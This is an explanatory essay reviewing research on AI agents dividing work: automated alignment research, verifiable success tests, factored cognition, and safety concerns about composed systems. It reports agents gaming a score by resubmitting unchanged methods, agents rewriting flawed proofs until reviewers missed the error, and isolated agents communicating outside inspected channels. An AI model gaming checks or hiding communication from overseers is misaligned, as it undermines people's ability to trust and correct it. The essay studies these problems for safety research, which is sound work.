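Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research whose results a program could score. They wanted to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). People chose the behaviours, the tests and the rules. Agents proposed new training methods, wrote the code, trained the models and used the scores to decide what to try next.

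Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked on the same behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five attempted the whole problem, so the work was closer to repetition than to decomposition, but they shared results and code on a forum. Every new attempt began with a fresh context and a file of notes on earlier attempts. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, which allowed roughly 150 attempts per behaviour.

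Each behaviour had three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The program then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every test to succeed.

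Methods also failed if they clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and other agents checked their code for forbidden data and help from stronger models. For every behaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement did not carry over, so the quality of the scoring also mattered.

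The agents also scored higher than 28 experienced safety researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. But the researchers had only one attempt and could not adjust their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best score was picked from about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say this was not a direct comparison.

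In a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap with the forum and 17.1% without it. In another comparison, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% when Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey. This is weak evidence that the forum and the survey help, because each condition had only one run and the complete system's scores in the two comparisons, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as the scores with and without the forum.

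Agents can also exploit a score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the best methods that Chen and colleagues report came from such a run.

This project and Kirgis and colleagues' spent similar amounts on the main agents. Chen and colleagues estimate about $4 an hour per agent, or at most $960 for five agents over 48 hours. Kirgis and colleagues' agents each used about $1,000 to $1,250 of their allowance. The scoring may explain much of the difference in results, because an agent in this project could find out within an hour that an idea had failed and try another. The project also needed less originality. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, which follows earlier published work.

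But the agents also had to meet different standards. Chen and colleagues' agents had to raise a score, while Kirgis and colleagues' had to produce work worth publishing at a leading conference. The comparison would be fairer if some of Chen and colleagues' agents couldn't see the score, or if the human authors in the other study graded results every hour.

### Do the successes share a simple test?

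In April 2026, Yan argued that three showcase software projects shared "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. The three were Cursor's browser, Carlini's compiler and a project in which agents made over 10,000 attempts to improve the code for training a small language model. Yan says the browser has 200,000 lines of code, while Lin says it has over a million.

The training project fits the description best, because a single number for the model's error or the training's efficiency showed whether a change had helped. The compiler mostly fits, because a program can check whether compiled code works, and GCC provided a correct version to compare with. But a good compiler also produces efficient code and is written in clear source code. The agents did badly on efficiency even though it is easy to measure.

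The browser is a weak example of Yan's point because Lin does not describe a test that compares its pages with those of an established browser, although a program could do this. The judging agent decided whether work should continue, which is different from deciding whether the browser was correct. Because Lin reports no criterion for correctness, the project is also weak evidence that agents can succeed without one.

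Bun came after Yan's remark and is real software with many users. Its criterion was verifiable but hardly simple, because it consisted of more than a million checks that developers had built up over years. The old version also specified almost everything the new one had to do. A new product would have neither such a test suite nor an earlier version to follow. Bun therefore extends Yan's claim to a complicated test suite without contradicting it.

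Two smaller Cursor projects come closer to counterexamples. In one, agents moved Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another over more than three weeks. The result passed the automatic checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review, which supports Yan. In the other, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster and added smooth zooming and motion blur, and Cursor accepted the code for its product. Speed can be measured, but whether movement looks good is partly a matter of taste. But Lin describes this as the work of a single long-running agent, so it does not show that a team can manage without a clear test.

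A project may not need an automatic verifier if a knowledgeable person can provide the same judgement at the right time. Lackenby's proof is the best example outside software. No program could check the proof and the reviewing agents could not complete it, but Lackenby could do both because he knew the subject well enough to see which parts of a flawed argument were worth keeping. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had only AI reviewers during the work, and they used the reviewers' criticism badly.

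In the compiler and Bun projects, agents also used the checks to decide what to do next. Each failing test or compiler error was a new task, and agents knew it was finished when the test passed or the error disappeared. A rejected research paper gives much less direction, because the reviewer may be objecting to one experiment or to the whole approach.

None of these projects clearly shows many agents producing good work over a long period without a reliable test or an expert's guidance. But developers choose which projects to publish, and success is much easier to demonstrate with a clear test, so the published projects could make such tests look more necessary than they are.

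## Whether intellectual work divides into small, separately checkable pieces

In most of the projects that went well, somebody understood what the whole was meant to be. Sumner planned the Bun port, and Lackenby knew which parts of a flawed proof to keep. A much stronger claim about dividing work is that nobody needs this overview. If that is true, many workers, each with a small piece and little background, could do difficult thinking together, and others could check the pieces one at a time.

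This idea is called factored cognition, and its main proponents were the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 more copies. With three levels of copies, about a million workers do 250,000 hours of thinking, or some 126 working years, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Ought treats what such a tree could and could not do as an open question.

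Christiano gives the example of a worker that can't tell whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. Someone can still ask it how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then compare the answers.

### Why safety researchers care

Developers usually train AI systems by rewarding good results, which gives them little control over the reasoning behind them. In a later tutorial, Ought contrasts this with systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise directly. If factored cognition worked, a capable system could consist of workers that each answer one short question and stop. These workers would need no long-range aims or plans beyond their own question.

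Running the full tree for every question would take far too much work. Christiano therefore proposed training a model to imitate the tree's answers, using copies of that model as the workers in a new tree, and repeating the process. Others have since proposed dividing tasks into extremely small pieces to improve reliability. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that this approach could solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies".

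The strong claim combines four premises, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Someone can cut the work into pieces that a worker understands from a short brief.
2. Finding the cut does not require the ability to do the whole.
3. Others can combine and check the answers without redoing the work.
4. If every piece is harmless, the whole is harmless too.

### Pieces that a short brief can explain

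A brief can be short when the pieces have little effect on each other. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic account of such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and called them nearly decomposable. According to the university notes *Chapter 8*, this means the interactions among the parts are weak but not negligible.

A house with well-insulated rooms is an example. Over a few minutes, the air in each room settles at an even temperature, regardless of conditions in the other rooms. Over a day, heat leaks through the walls, so each room's temperature comes to depend on the others, but only on how warm they are overall, so someone in charge of one room needs to know very little about the rest.

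Much of the work that agents have divided successfully consists of nearly independent pieces. Labelling one question in a long list doesn't depend on the other questions, and most files in Carlini's compiler project could be debugged separately. But some pairs of files failed only in combination, and a merger between two companies can change both boards. These weak interactions are easy to leave out of a brief, and they may matter more as a project goes on.

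Other findings show that a short brief can lose a lot of information. Akay and colleagues found that subagents fell furthest behind a single call on tasks that needed a chain of reasoning. Stojanovska and colleagues found that coordinators put wrong details into their briefs, and Liu found that agents learned less when they could pass on only short notes.

Christiano describes a much harder case, in which workers who have never encountered calculus, and who each work for only one day, have to write a good textbook on general relativity. None could learn the subject in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many workers, who would still have to write correct sentences about relativity. Christiano calls this a hard problem and has no ready solution.

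In late 2018, Ought ran a more modest experiment, a relay in which 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes at a time. Each player received the puzzle and the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 players failed to remove a one-line bug.

One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

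The relay is weak evidence against factored cognition. The players spent 48 hours in total and averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, while one person would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains may have run out of players. The players were also inexperienced at working this way, and the organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

### Finding the cut

A tree of short questions can in principle carry out any algorithm, but it may fail because no worker could find the right one. Ought proposed making the choice of algorithm a question too. One worker, with help from its own assistants, would answer "What approach should we take to this problem?", and other workers would carry out the approach.

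The findings so far give limited support to the idea that intellectual work divides this way. Once a person had written the subproblems, Zhou and colleagues' model solved maths problems it had previously failed, and Zhang and colleagues' recursive model did much better with hints on how to decompose its tasks. People supplied the steps in the million-step run, and Meyerson and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of good decompositions as an open question. Most of the models Liang and colleagues tested did worse when they had to divide competition problems.

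Models have found useful ways to divide web searches and multiplication, but both tasks are easy to divide. Cursor's planning agents decided how to divide the work of building a whole browser, but the browser's quality is uncertain.

The Bun port shows why a successful plan is not enough to support the premise. Sumner planned the port in far less time than engineers would have needed to carry it out, but he already understood Bun and lacked time rather than ability. To support the strong claim, workers who could not do the whole task even with plenty of time would have to produce a good plan.

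### Checking an argument one step at a time

Simon used a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, to illustrate the value of checking pieces separately. A burglar who can test only complete combinations needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500. A failing test in a software project is a little like a missing click, because it shows which piece still needs work. Many intellectual tasks have no such signal, so someone has to judge each piece.

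In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument by checking each step separately. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, true or not, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

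Ought compared three versions of each argument. Judges saw the claim alone, the claim with supporting and opposing quotations, or one step of a longer argument. The longer arguments averaged 4.2 steps.

| | Claim alone | One step | Longer argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

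Judges who saw only separate steps rejected almost all the false claims, but also most of the true ones. Rejecting true claims is likely when every step must pass. If a sound step passes 81% of the time and the steps are independent, an argument with 4.2 steps passes about 42% of the time, which is the share of true claims accepted in the last column. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

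Even these scores are optimistic. Judges disagreed widely, so Ought had to choose how to combine their estimates and how high an estimate had to be to pass. It made these choices separately for each version after seeing the data. With other reasonable choices, only 55% of verdicts on the longer arguments were correct. The results also don't establish that longer arguments worked better than single steps.

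The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was spread across the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a short quotation.

In another argument, the smaller claims established that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China, but not that the reviewer was glad its political message was spreading. Judges missed this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because opposing evidence had to be a quotation, and no quotation shows that something is missing. Ought looked more closely at the errors under one setting and found that overlooked gaps contributed to eight of nine wrongly accepted claims.

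True claims could also be hard to divide. A paragraph may make clear that a reviewer likes a film even though no single sentence does. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve cases in which Ought wrongly rejected a true claim in that setting.

The checking also required a lot of reading. Each longer argument received about 32 judgements. If every judge read 400 characters, they read nearly 13,000 in total, more than twice the length of a whole review, which might have 5,000. The method would be more useful for a library too large for anyone to read, but Ought did not test it at that scale.

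The experiment tested only the premise about checking, because experts who had read the whole review had already worked out how to divide the work. These experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. Ought hoped that larger trees and explanations in rebuttals would help. Larger trees could make each step easier, but they would also add steps, all of which have to pass. When EleutherAI, a research group, tried factored cognition on arithmetic with a language model, it found more mistakes as the problems became more deeply nested.

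Results from later work with AI agents are also mixed. Bun's tests made it possible to check a huge translation without redoing it, but reviewing agents could not turn two machine-learning papers into acceptable research. A piece of work seems to be separately checkable when it has a clear standard of its own, but not when its value depends on the rest of the work.

### Is the problem in the work or in the training?

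Most of this evidence comes from people or models with little practice in working this way. It therefore has two plausible readings.

On one reading, current systems work because a capable coordinator keeps track of the whole task. Yan considers networks of freely negotiating agents mostly a distraction, and recommends a manager that divides the work and combines the results. Cheap models often do well as subagents, but in SwarmResearch, MiniMax-M2.5 worked as a subagent and performed poorly as a coordinator. Yang and Shi's single agent also outperformed their team when it followed the same planning procedure in one context window. If this reading is right, difficult work needs one agent that understands how the pieces fit together, and the workers can't replace that understanding by exchanging short messages.

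The other explanation is that agents delegate badly because developers have hardly trained them to do it, just as people need experience before they can run a large project. Yan explains several of Cognition's problems this way, including the weak primary model's poor judgement about when to ask for help. The managers had been trained to delegate small tasks, and the subagents had never needed to share discoveries. Zhang and colleagues improved a small recursive model with a little training, and Moonshot's coordinator stopped delegating until it was rewarded for doing so.

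The readings make different predictions:

| Test | If an overview is essential | If training is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hide most of the project from a coordinator trained to delegate | Results fall sharply | Results fall little, because the coordinator has learned to ask for what it needs |
| Train a weak coordinator to delegate | It remains much worse than a strong one | It closes most of the gap |
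| Use a stronger coordinator with no extra training in delegation | The team improves considerably | The team improves little |
| Train on easily divided tasks, then test on tasks with closely connected pieces | Little improvement | Clear improvement |

Existing results don't settle whether training a model to delegate helps more than training it on ordinary work. Cognition's SWE-1.6 was better than SWE-1.5 at consulting a stronger model, but it was also a better programmer, so the improvement could have come from better delegation or better programming. Some of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' small model probably came from learning the scaffold's commands. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model for the same amount of time, one on delegation and one on ordinary work, and compare them with equal budgets.

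Both readings could be partly right. Training can teach a coordinator to write clear briefs and a subagent to report surprises, which should help whenever the pieces interact weakly, but it can't remove the dependencies between classes in a school timetable. If a well-trained coordinator succeeded but still needed to understand the whole project, its success would not confirm the strong claim.

The strong claim is also hard to refute with small experiments. Its supporters expected success from much larger trees of subtasks, with models doing most of the work, not from a few people spending 15 minutes each on the hardest exercises in a textbook. A failed relay therefore does not rule out the claim, but so far no experiment has shown that such a tree would succeed.

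### Whether harmless pieces make a harmless whole

A burglar could ask one assistant which houses on a street have valuable art, another which owners are on holiday, and a third how a certain lock works. Each answer might be harmless on its own, and none of the assistants would know what the burglar was planning. Here a person has the bad aim, but a harder question for AI safety is whether a harmful plan could arise from how the pieces fit together, without any worker intending it.

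Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-risk research institute MIRI, wrote a critique of Christiano's proposal, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines good people who each carry out a few steps of a large computation, and argues that if none of them understands the computation, their goodness can't influence what it does. Making the workers better able to understand it would help, but would also move the proposal away from having each worker see only a small piece.

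Christiano agrees that well-meaning workers can carry out a harmful process. He argues that harm comes from optimisation, meaning a search for whatever achieves some goal. He hopes to begin with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation. He describes his difference with Yudkowsky as "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposes settling it with concrete tests.

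Simon gives a general reason for caution in a passage quoted in the notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*. He observes that inferring the properties of a whole is not trivial, even for someone who knows its parts and the laws of their interaction.

Performance tests provide little evidence about this premise. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly makes the computer's memory emit phone signals. Checking that the program solves the cube is easy, but checking that it does nothing else is much harder. Similarly, MAKER's perfect run shows that its votes produced the right moves, and Bun's tests show that the new code does what the old code did. Neither result shows that a system of many agents would avoid harmful actions that nobody had thought to test for, and a system's poor performance does not show that it is dangerous.

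Some performance failures suggest how a safety failure might happen. In Google's AI co-mathematician, agents sometimes rewrote a faulty proof until the reviewers stopped noticing the error. Repeated revision and review could select for arguments that looked right, even if no agent intended to deceive. Yudkowsky fears a more serious version, in which a powerful system searches for whatever its weaker human or AI judges will approve. Christiano proposes using a more capable overseer that can examine how the weaker agent reached its decision. He considers this a hard, unsolved problem.

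The agents in current products also differ from the workers Christiano had in mind. Coordinators pursue a goal for hours or days, and many subagents can search the web, run code and read shared files. The separation between agents needs checking too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other. If agents can exchange messages outside the channels that people inspect, checking each assigned piece does not cover everything they do.

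A direct safety test would split a harmful project into pieces that each look innocent, give them to a team of agents, and measure how often a worker or reviewer notices the harm. It would also need ordinary projects, to find out whether the team takes harmful steps that nobody requested. A single agent that sees the whole project should get the same tasks for comparison, because dividing the work could hide a harmful purpose that one agent would have recognised.
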